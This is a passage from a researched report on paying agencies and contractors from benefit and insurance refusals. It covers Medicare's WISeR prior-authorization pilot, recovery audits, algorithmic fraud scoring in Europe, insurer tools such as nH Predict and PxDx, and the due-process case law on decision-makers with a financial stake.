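The evidence for a financial motive is weaker than in the Dutch case. HMRC had won extra Treasury funding based on the pilot's early results, and its performance measures counted losses prevented but not the effect on claimants. But HMRC told the auditors it had dropped the check because experienced staff were unavailable and the temporary replacements could not do it. The audit office blamed poor oversight and found no requirement for the team to fund itself from terminated claims.

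HMRC still had little money to lose from its mistakes. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, though it had initially assumed savings of £128 million for the first year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 23 pence for each family whose payments it wrongly suspended.

### SyRI and the scoring systems in France, Denmark and Sweden

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government system that combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and its ruling did not depend on SyRI having produced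 a false debt. The government did not appeal.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients to choose whom to check for overpayments. Campaigners who obtained the code for earlier versions of the scoring system found that being poor or out of work raised a person's score. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it was discriminatory. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025.

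Amnesty International made similar objections to Denmark's benefits agency in a campaign report in November 2024. It reported that the agency used up to 60 models to look for fraud and that some of them singled out people with foreign ties. That same month, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet found that a Swedish system wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. The Swedish data protection authority began investigating, and in 2025 the social insurance agency stopped using the system.

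All these agencies wanted to reduce overpayments, and CNAF built its model to do this. But the complaints against the agencies are about secrecy and bias, and do not show that any of them had to fund its checks from the money it recovered, as the Dutch benefits department did.

The agencies reply that a score only decides which files a person examines. This is a fair answer to the charge that a computer is convicting people of fraud, but it is less reassuring about what happens after selection. The Dutch risk model also only chose files, and the officials who examined them could still reclaim a year's benefit over a missing signature.

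## What changes when a contractor or insurer is paid from refusals?

A company that earns a share of the savings from refusals has a direct stake in each one. The main current example is a pilot in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Since January 2026, six technology companies have been reviewing certain treatments for Medicare, and they can earn part of what Medicare saves when they refuse one. They lose the payment if a doctor or patient wins an appeal, but a patient who is refused a treatment in advance can appeal only after having it. Early records show long delays and thousands of refusals, but nobody has established how many were wrong.

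### How the pilot works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating someone. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), changes this for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. About 207,500 people in those states received at least one of the 13 in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

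The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one company for each state. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treatment, and its software and clinicians check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the doctor treats the patient first instead, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that Medicare's regular claims contractors must follow the WISeR company's decision. When those contractors do their own reviews, CMS covers their costs whatever they decide, but the WISeR companies earn nothing from an approval.

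### What one refusal earns

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out four terms that determine the payment for a refused request. The *regional benchmark* is Medicare's average spending in the area on visits that include the service. The *discount* reduces this amount, and the *payment rate* is the company's share of what remains. The *quality adjustment* lowers the result if the company's decisions are inaccurate or late. If the discount is a simple percentage reduction, the payment is:

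B × (1 − d) × r × q

Here B is the benchmark, d the discount, r the payment rate and q the quality adjustment. CMS gives no percentages in this document, so the nerve stimulator example below relies on assumptions.

| Term | Assumption | Amount after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | KFF's national average for stimulator services in 2024 | $17,200 |
| Discount | 10% (invented) | $15,480 |
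| Payment rate | 20% (the maximum alleged in a lawsuit) | $3,096 |
| Quality adjustment, good score | No reduction | $3,096 |
| Quality adjustment, poor score | 10% reduction | $2,786 |

The 20 per cent figure comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot. Courthouse News quotes its allegation that companies can receive "as much as 20%" of the savings. The 10 per cent reduction comes from the records, in which EFF found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

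CMS can calculate the benchmark from historical or comparison prices, and the choice could matter a lot for skin substitutes. KFF reports that Medicare paid an average of $1,470 per square centimetre for them in 2024 but cut the rate to about $127 in January 2026. A benchmark based on 2024 prices would reward a company for savings Medicare had already made by cutting the price.

When the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid for that claim, but keeps the other three terms.

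In the example, Medicare keeps $14,104 of the $17,200, so the operator gains more from a refusal than its contractor does. Both profit from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges.

### Do the safeguards remove the gain?

A licensed clinician must review every refusal. The review should catch some of the software's mistakes, although the clinician works for the company that earns the fee. In Michigan, staff who followed the agency's rules still got 44 per cent of fraud findings wrong, which is a reason not to rely on this check alone.

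Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company bears the cost of every review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS argues that this rewards the company for getting the decision right the first time. National Law Review reports that if a doctor resubmits a request, CMS withholds the payment for up to a year to see whether the refusal stands.

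The clawback takes away the company's payment if someone later wins an appeal. But according to DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026), a doctor whose request the company has refused can appeal only after performing the service, submitting a claim and having Medicare deny it. For a stimulator, this means implanting the device with about $17,200 at risk. If no doctor will take that risk, the patient cannot appeal and the clawback never applies.

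The clawback should work better when the doctor treats the patient before seeking approval, because the doctor has already done the work and can appeal as soon as Medicare denies the claim. The pilot therefore protects patients least when they seek approval before treatment, which is what it encourages them to do.

Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests for stimulators. Doctors resubmit 60 and get approval, and they give up on 30. In the other 10 cases they operate anyway and appeal, winning eight. The company loses its payment in 68 cases but keeps it in 32, which earns it $99,072 before costs, or about $991 per wrong refusal.

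For a service with a benchmark of $600, the same percentages would give a payment of $108 and an average gain of about $35 per wrong refusal. A clinician's review could easily cost more than that. CMS's argument about getting it right the first time is therefore quite convincing for cheap services but much less so for expensive ones. Most people who receive WISeR services get pain treatments, which KFF found were cheaper on average than stimulators.

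CMS also audits the companies' decisions and lowers their quality scores for errors. Unlike the clawback, a lower score can reduce payments for refusals that nobody appealed. But if 300 of 1,000 paid refusals were wrong, a 10 per cent cut would still leave the company with the equivalent of 900 payments, compared with 700 if it had made only the correct refusals.

The greater threat to a company is that CMS can withhold all payment or remove it from the pilot, which is due to run until the end of 2031. Whether this deters wrong refusals depends on how many files CMS checks and whether it is willing to lose a contractor.

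### Refusals and delays in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit and began releasing in September 2026. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a further 800 pages in October. These included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

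The table combines these records with approval rates that two of the companies gave to journalists.

| State and company | Decisions | Problems CMS raised | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere Health | Approved 62% at first, 84% after physician review | – | Most approvals came the same day |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | Approved 88% immediately | – | Clinicians approve many of the rest |
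| Washington, Virtix Health | Refused more requests than it approved in the first three months | 17 March: blank or incomplete letters, questionable patterns of denial | No written reply in the release |
| New Jersey, Genzeon | – | 6 February: 459 cases awaiting decision letters, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | – | 27 February: no decision letters sent | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
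| Ohio, Innovaccer | Planned to approve everything until its software was ready | 20 February: portal still closed after an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. This is a lot compared with the 207,500 people who received the services in all six states in the whole of 2024. But doctors can resubmit requests, so one patient may account for several refusals.

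PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* compares the Texas figures, which the Washington Post reported, with an approval rate above 92 per cent in private Medicare plans. That gap may be smaller now, since KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that these plans refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. CMS chose the pilot's services because it thought they were prone to waste, so a lower approval rate would be expected even if the companies made no mistakes.

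Cohere's physicians approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first. This suggests that clinician review can change the outcome, but it does not show whether the physicians were right to refuse the remaining 16 per cent.

The evidence of delay is much stronger. CMS expects a decision within three days, but EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In April, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot, published *Snapshot Report*, with survey results from 16 Washington hospitals. According to the report, procedures that had taken about two weeks were now taking four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's medical system was waiting 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections.

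Even in Oklahoma, where most approvals are immediate, the new approval requirement can delay care. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who drove two and a half hours for his regular injection and learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He had to go home and return about a month later.

Poor preparation explains much of the delay better than profit does. CMS launched the pilot only six months after announcing it. A month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and that it would have to approve every request automatically. It would earn nothing from those approvals, yet in March doctors in Ohio were still complaining that patients in pain were waiting for answers. Innovaccer also told hospitals that it was having trouble with returned mail and no longer accepted medical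 records by post, according to slides in its *CMS WISeR Model*.

Michael Edgerly's case is closer to a wrong refusal. His doctor recommended a spinal injection for the 78-year-old retired mailman's severe back pain, but the pilot denied it on 4 March. Edgerly tried to pay for the injection himself, but could not get it while his doctor was challenging the decision. Approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. Cantwell reports that Edgerly could walk again after the injection.

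The reversal suggests the first decision was wrong, though the doctor may have supplied better evidence the second time. Since Edgerly had not yet had the injection, the challenge was probably a resubmission and not a formal Medicare appeal, so an appeal overturn rate would not include his case.

Another warning sign is that CMS, in a letter to Virtix, questioned whether the company's denials followed the pilot's guidance. But Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. In June, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) published a letter in which House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data.

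### The GAO finding and Congress

GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance, that participation was voluntary and that coverage rules had not changed. GAO replied that participation was voluntary for the technology companies but largely involuntary for doctors. It also found that the pilot effectively gave the companies the power to decide claims, and that their technology and pay could affect the results. GAO did not examine individual cases, and said the pilot's effects on coverage decisions were still unclear.

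Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* cites an anonymous engineer at one of the companies, who said that CMS employees made the final decisions and that the AI was not very different from older text-analysis software. If he is right, the companies have less power to profit from refusals than the pilot's rules suggest. But his account conflicts with CMS's published procedure and with GAO's reading of it.

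CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing some of these services. KFF found that Medicare's annual spending on skin substitutes grew from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors had reported several instances of fraud. But most of the increase came from higher prices. CMS expects its separate price cut, which doesn't involve paying anyone to refuse treatment, to reduce this spending by nearly 90 per cent in 2026.

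GAO's finding allowed the pilot's opponents in the Senate to force a vote on repeal, which they lost by 46 to 50 on 16 July. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. In June, however, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would have banned federal spending on the pilot. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again to stop the pilot through the next spending bill.

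CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. Delays of several weeks would be far more dangerous for those services than for most of the current ones.

### Recovery auditors and the appeals backlog

Medicare has paid reviewers by results before. Its recovery audit contractors examine paid claims and receive a percentage of the overpayments they recover. A trial ran from 2005 to 2008, and Congress decided in 2006 to make the programme permanent and nationwide. In the national programme, most fees were between 9 and 12.5 per cent. The contractors can also earn a fee for finding underpayments.

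During the trial, an auditor had to return its fee only if the hospital won at the first level of appeal. The permanent programme required repayment if the hospital won at any level. This clawback is stronger in practice than WISeR's because the hospital has already treated the patient and can appeal without taking a new medical or financial risk.

Auditors often challenged short hospital stays, arguing that the patient did not need to be admitted. The hospital could then lose its entire payment for the admission, even if the treatment itself had been necessary.

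The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that hospitals and other providers had appealed about 6 per cent of the overpayments that auditors identified in 2010 and 2011, and won about 44 per cent of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed only about 2.6 per cent of all findings. As in Michigan, the share reversed on appeal is not the error rate, because providers never appealed most of these findings.

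Appeals to Medicare's administrative law judges then rose from 41,733 in fiscal year 2010 to 432,534 in fiscal year 2014, according to GAO. The auditors' work was a major cause, although appeals over other kinds of claims also increased. The law gave judges 90 days to decide, but many hospitals waited years. Medicare could recover the disputed money after a hospital lost at the second level of appeal, before a judge had heard the case.

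In 2014 CMS offered hospitals 68 per cent of the value of certain disputed claims if they dropped their appeals. In 2018 a federal court ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to clear the remaining 426,594 appeals by the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The prospect of repaying its fee deters an auditor much less when it can keep the money for years before a judge decides.

CMS announced changes to the fee rules at the end of 2014. Auditors would have to wait for their fee until the second level of appeal was over, keep their overturn rate at the first level below 10 per cent and achieve an accuracy rate of at least 95 per cent. One auditor, CGI Federal, had already sued over the delay in payment. A federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 2015, finding the delay inconsistent with normal commercial practice.

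### What the audits saved

The best evidence in favour of these audits comes from the economist Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024). She compared hospitals on either side of the borders between audit regions, where similar hospitals faced more or less aggressive auditors. She estimated that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar spent on monitoring. Most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients afterwards, and a smaller part from money the auditors recovered.

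Fewer admissions could mean that sick people were going without care. To test this, Shi compared emergency patients who arrived shortly before and shortly after midnight. A new rule based on how many midnights a patient spent in hospital made the later arrivals' admissions more likely to be audited. Hospitals became less likely to admit these patients, but Shi found no evidence that their health suffered. Hospitals also spent more on administration, mostly at the start, including on software to assess whether an admission was necessary.

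This is strong evidence that paying auditors by results can reduce waste. But Shi measured savings and health, not the share of audit findings that were correct. Inaccurate audits could also save money if hospitals avoided legitimate admissions to escape being audited. Her findings on health do not apply directly to WISeR, because a recovery audit happens after treatment, while WISeR can delay treatment.

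### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Private insurers can profit from refusals even without a special fee. Companies that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, receive a fixed sum for each member and can keep part of what they do not spend on care. If a member wins an appeal, the insurer usually only pays for the care it should have covered.

In November 2023, families of two deceased members filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. They allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to override doctors and stop paying for nursing home care too early. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with records of earlier patients. One of the members, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says they paid about $150,000 for his care after UnitedHealth stopped covering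 it.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90 per cent, because patients win more than 90 per cent of their appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals unreviewed. The reversals are a good reason to investigate, but they do not establish a 90 per cent error rate.

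UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, and that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If that is accurate, staff had little freedom to treat the prediction as only a guide.

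A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise fits the families' account but does not prove that nH Predict caused it or that the additional refusals were wrong. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the legal claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith proceed.

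### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The insurer Cigna used a simpler system, PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim appears on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for a test or treatment. If not, it sends the claim to a doctor for refusal.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they signed off refusals in batches without opening patients' files. In an internal document about adding another test to the system, the company estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

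Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also says the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That is a fair distinction from WISeR and nH Predict, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that their plans required a doctor to decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

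## Does the law let someone with money at stake accuse or judge?

The US Constitution bars people from judging a case when they, or a budget they manage, stand to gain substantially from a finding of guilt. It restricts people much less when they have money at stake but only accuse. An automated finding that becomes final unless someone objects is hard to classify, because it starts as an accusation but is often the only decision anyone makes. None of the leading cases involved software, so how they apply to automated systems is open to dispute.

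### A mayor paid for convictions

During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, convicted a man named Tumey of possessing alcohol, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. Jail time counted toward the fine at 60 cents a day, so working it off would have taken 167 days.

The mayor received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Between May and December 1923, he earned $696.35 from liquor cases on top of his salary. State law let him try people from anywhere in a county of more than half a million people, and it split the fines between the state and the village. His court collected over $20,000 in those months. The state took $8,992.50, the village put about $7,170 into its general and safety funds, and much of the rest paid the prosecutor and detectives. When residents petitioned against the "liquor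 court", the mayor replied that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). Chief Justice Taft wrote that a procedure denies due process if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour the prosecution. The $12 the mayor received for convicting Tumey was enough to break this rule, and so was his responsibility for the village's finances. Ohio had argued that such small fees were traditional, but Taft found no such tradition in England. From 1388, justices of the peace there drew four shillings a day from a fund of fines, whether or not they convicted.

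Ohio also argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine. Taft answered that Tumey was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. Someone who relies on *Tumey* to challenge an automated system's finding therefore only has to show who decided and what that person stood to gain, without proving that the finding was false or knowing the system's error rate.

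### Indirect gains

A judge can have an unacceptable interest in a case without gaining personally. Justice Brennan recounts in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville, Ohio* (1972) that the mayor of Monroeville convicted a driver of two traffic offences and fined him $50 for each. None of the money went to the mayor, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court had supplied between 37 and 50 per cent of its revenue over five years, according to LexPlug's *Ward v. Village of Monroeville*. The Supreme Court held that this was also an unacceptable temptation. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), it had allowed a mayor to try cases when he was on a fixed salary and was only one of five members of the city's governing commission.

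A financial gain can disqualify a decision-maker even if it doesn't come from a fine. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an Alabama board could not hear charges against optometrists employed by a company, Lee Optical. The board's members all belonged to the association that had brought the charges. They also had their own practices and could expect more customers if Lee's optometrists lost their licences. This reasoning could help someone challenge a decision that saves the operator money without producing a penalty.

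*Caperton* went further, because the judge had no financial interest in the outcome. A jury had ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman spent $3 million supporting a candidate for West Virginia's highest court, more than all the candidate's other supporters combined. The candidate won, refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (Kennedy, 2009) held that the judge should have withdrawn. The test was whether the probability of bias was objectively too high, so nobody had to prove actual bias.

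Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a "probability of bias" was too vague for judges to apply. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and such cases would be rare. *Caperton* therefore helps show what a claimant has to prove, but it only weakly supports treating every financial incentive as unconstitutional.

### More freedom for accusers

Jerrico, a company managing about 40 restaurants, broke child labour rules more than 150 times. A regional official of the US Department of Labor assessed penalties of $103,000, including $84,500 for wilful violations. Jerrico objected, and an administrative law judge found the violations were not wilful and cut the total to $18,500. The company then sued, arguing that the official had a reason to set high penalties because the money went back to his agency.

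The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Marshall v. Jerrico*. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1980) compared the official to a prosecutor, who does not have to be neutral. The official heard no witnesses and settled no disputes. If the employer objected, the official had to prove his case before a judge whose office received none of the penalties. Justice Marshall also quoted *Tumey* as saying that a legislature "may, and often ought to, stimulate prosecutions for crime" by offering rewards.

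The financial incentive was weak in any case. No official's pay depended on the penalties, which came to less than 1 per cent of the agency's budget. In 1977, the year with the highest penalties, the agency collected $650,000 but returned $870,000 of unspent money to the Treasury. The one time it shared penalties with regional offices, it based the shares on what they had spent on enforcement, not on what they had collected.

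Marshall warned that an accuser's personal financial interest in enforcement could "raise serious constitutional questions", but did not say how large the interest would have to be. He also left open whether the rule might be stricter when the money influenced the choice of whom to prosecute than when it made officials more zealous in general.

### Where courts have drawn the line since

Two rulings from 2019 applied the stricter rule to judges in New Orleans. The judges of the criminal court there controlled a fund that paid for staff and running costs, but not for their own salaries. About a quarter of the fund came from fines and fees they imposed. In *Cain v. White*, the federal appeals court for the region held that the judges could not neutrally decide whether defendants were able to pay. In *Caliste v. Cantrell*, it reached the same conclusion about a magistrate who set bail, because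 the fund received 1.8 per cent of the value of each commercial bail bond.

In *Brucker v. City of Doraville* (2022), another federal appeals court reached the opposite result. The Georgia city, which relied on fines for part of its budget, had prosecuted Hilda Brucker over the condition of her house and driveway. The court ruled for the city because the city's judge had no responsibility for its finances. The council could replace him, but the court thought this too weak a link to the budget. In Ferguson, by contrast, a senior official had defended reappointing the judge by saying that the city could not afford any drop in fines. *Brucker* suggests that a challenge would need evidence of pressure like that, beyond the council's power to choose the judge.

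The 2018 ruling in *Harjo v. City of Albuquerque* is the most useful for people challenging an accuser. Police seized Arlene Harjo's car after her son drove it drunk. Sales of seized cars paid for the city's forfeiture programme, including its prosecutors, and a federal district court found that the programme in effect set its own budget. The court held there was a realistic possibility that the money would distort the prosecutors' judgment. However, a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

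The table gives the rules that result from these cases.

| Role | Personal gain | Gain for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | Unconstitutional unless trivial (*Tumey*) | Unconstitutional if substantial and the judge manages the money (*Ward*, *Cain*, *Caliste*), but allowed if the link is remote (*Dugan*, *Brucker*) |
| Accusing | Unsettled: *Jerrico* gave a warning but no rule | Allowed if remote (*Jerrico*), but one court ruled against a programme that funded itself (*Harjo*) |

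### Indiana's contingency-fee prosecutors

Indiana is the only state that lets private lawyers bring civil forfeiture cases for a contingency fee. Private lawyers bring these cases in about 35 counties and earned $1.3 million from them over three fiscal years, according to the Institute for Justice's *Indiana Civil Forfeiture Class Action*. The institute represents Amya Sparger-Withers in a challenge to the system.

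Joshua Taylor, the lawyer pursuing her property, dropped his case within days of her lawsuit, returned the property and argued that she had nothing left to sue about. The Institute for Justice (2022) reported that the court let her continue on behalf of others because Taylor could have ended any individual's challenge the same way. The Australian government had tried something similar when it recalculated the debts of people who challenged Robodebt in court.

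In February 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana upheld the fees. Its *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024) treats *Jerrico* as a narrow decision that left the *Tumey* passage about rewards intact. Judge James Sweeney criticised *Brucker* for turning Marshall's statement that a financial interest "may" raise serious questions into a statement that it does. But he admitted the opposing argument had some merit, since it was "hard to imagine a financial interest more direct" than a contingency fee.

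Sweeney also concluded that, even if he had misread *Jerrico*, the fees did not offend a principle of justice so rooted in American tradition that it counted as fundamental. For roughly the first century under the Constitution, private people often prosecuted offenders and earned rewards for winning. In some cases they still can, for example by suing someone who defrauded the government and keeping a share of the money recovered. Sweeney noted that civil libertarians once preferred private prosecution because a state monopoly might let people with political connections escape prosecution.

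This history is good evidence that paying accusers has precedent in American law. Sweeney also argued that an accuser's zeal is harmless because each side makes its best case and a neutral judge finds the truth. That argument is less convincing when nobody defends the case, because the judge hears only one side. In a sample of court records described in the Institute for Justice's *New Study* (2025), owners contested more than a third of Indiana forfeitures, so in most cases the judge may have heard only from the lawyer who would be paid for winning.

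The same study found that prosecutors' official reports to legislators gave the share of contested cases as 0.2 per cent. The reports also left out almost 30 per cent of known cases from 2016 to 2021. More than 70 per cent of the missing cases came from counties that use contingency fees. Those counties may bring more cases, so this does not show that the fees caused the omissions.

Sparger-Withers appealed in March 2024, and 55 current and former prosecutors and law enforcement officials filed a brief in the case, according to Justia's *Amya Sparger-Withers v. Joshua Taylor, et al* (2024). The Institute for Justice was still waiting for a decision in November 2025, and its page on the case listed none in November 2026. Sweeney ruled only on the lawyers' fees, not on whether the rest of Indiana's forfeiture system is constitutional.

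### Does an automated system accuse or judge?

Suppose an agency's software compares two databases, sends a letter alleging fraud, and treats the finding as final if the person does not reply within 30 days. The agency keeps the penalty. No court in the cases above ruled on a system like this, so how those cases apply to it is a matter of analysis.

*Jerrico* gives the agency its best argument that it only accuses. The child labour penalties in that case also became final if the employer did not object within 15 days, and the Court saw nothing wrong with this. The agency could compare the letter to a prosecutor's complaint and the tribunal to a judge. It could add that software has no career or salary at stake, and that a low threshold for accusing people reflects general zeal, which the Court tolerated in *Jerrico*, and not a grudge against anyone.

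The accused person could argue that the Court in *Marshall v. Jerrico* did not need to consider people who never object, because Jerrico had objected. The case set a stricter rule for judges than for accusers because judges make the final decision, but when nobody replies, the agency makes it. Michigan's system even decided a disputed question this way, by treating silence as proof that the person had knowingly misled the agency. About 93 per cent of its fraud findings never reached an appeal. An Indiana lawyer whose opponent fails to appear still needs a judge to order the forfeiture, but Michigan's agency could take tax refunds without a judge's order.

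The point about software is also weak, because people chose its rules and threshold. If those people manage a budget that the penalties support, the temptation affects them when they design the system, and the software then applies their choice to everyone.

The argument that the system acts as a judge seems stronger when the agency can treat a person's silence as proof and then collect the money. It seems weaker when a letter only asks for payslips, even if the agency hopes to recover money. But a court could still rule for the agency without extending *Jerrico* very far, particularly if most people received the letter and had a realistic chance to object.

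The classification also determines whether a later hearing can cure the problem. Monroeville's driver could have had a completely new trial before another court, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough because he was entitled to a "neutral and detached judge in the first instance". It saw no sign that the chance of reversal would reduce the mayor's incentive to convict. In *Jerrico*, the Court said the hearing before the administrative law judge was the first judgment, so there was no earlier biased judgment to cure. The same appeal tribunal could therefore be adequate if the automated finding is an accusation but inadequate if it is a judgment.

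In a footnote in *Ward*, the Court limited its decision to defendants who contest the charge, and left open whether a mayor with the same interest could accept a voluntary guilty plea. An agency could also argue, then, that not responding to an accusation is like pleading guilty. That comparison is reasonable for someone who read the letter and decided not to argue, but not for Michelle Davison, who says she learned of Michigan's accusation when the state took her tax refund.

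Even if the system counts as a judge, a challenge succeeds only if the operator has a large enough financial interest. Michigan's penalties went into an account that paid for the agency's own administration, so the case against the agency is stronger than the one in Jerrico, though a court would ask how much of the budget the penalties supplied and who controlled it. Robodebt would be harder to challenge under these tests because its officers had fixed salaries and the money went to the national government, where it was a tiny part of the budget. Savings targets might change that if an official's pay or job depended on them, but the Supreme Court has not settled how much such pressure is too much.

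### When a contractor makes the finding

Due process limits the government, so someone challenging a company on due process grounds must first show that it was acting for the state. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor whom North Carolina had hired to treat prisoners was acting for the state. But in *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), it held that private insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for injured workers' treatment while checking whether the treatment was necessary, even though state law allowed it.

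The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot look more like the doctor. The government hired them to review its spending, and Medicare's regular claims contractors must follow their decisions. UnitedHealth has a better argument that it resembles the insurers in *Sullivan*, because it decides what its own plans will cover. But the comparison is imperfect, because federal money pays for those plans and federal rules govern what they must cover. A software company that only writes code to an agency's instructions is even further from making the decision. None of this exempts the agency itself, which is part of the state no matter who built the system.

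The U.S. Supreme Court came close to ruling on a contractor's financial incentive in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982). Private insurers processed Medicare claims for the government and chose the hearing officers who ruled on disputes. The Court upheld this arrangement because the insurers paid claims with federal money and had no financial interest in refusing them, unlike the companies in WISeR.

The government could answer that these companies make only an initial decision and that later appeals go to people with no stake in the result. In *Schweiker*, by contrast, the hearing officer's decision was final. But a WISeR patient who is refused treatment in advance must get the treatment before appealing, so the company's refusal may be the last decision in practice. If so, the pilot is easier to challenge for requests made before treatment than for claims reviewed afterwards.

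### England, Australia and the European Convention

English law automatically disqualifies a judge who has a direct financial interest in a case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, although nobody thought the shares had influenced him. For most other kinds of bias, the test from *Porter v Magill* (2001) is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the tribunal was biased.

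In *Ebner v Official Trustee* (2000), Australia's High Court dropped the rule that automatically disqualified judges with a financial interest in a case. It asks instead whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that the judge would not decide impartially, and the person objecting must explain how the interest could affect the decision. The judge in *Ebner* had an indirect interest in a bank's shares but could hear a case that mattered to the bank, because the outcome would not noticeably affect the share price.

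The High Court has also ruled against an accuser helping to judge when no money was involved. In *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), a council officer helped prosecute a woman whose dog had injured someone, and then sat on the panel that decided whether the council should destroy the dog. The court held that the officer's two roles created a reasonable fear of bias, even though another official formally made the decision.

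By analogy, *Isbester* would help someone whose debt was reviewed by the officer who raised it, but it would help less against a scheme like Robodebt as a whole. Parliament can give a department the job of calculating debts and reviewing its own decisions, and a court has to apply the rule against bias within that arrangement. If every official whose department benefits from a debt were disqualified, nobody could assess taxes.

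Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to an independent and impartial tribunal when a case decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. It allows a biased first decision more readily than *Ward* does. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officials could punish minor traffic offences as long as the accused could take the case to a court that met Article 6's requirements. On that reasoning, an operator that keeps the penalties could issue automated fines if a court could examine each one afresh.

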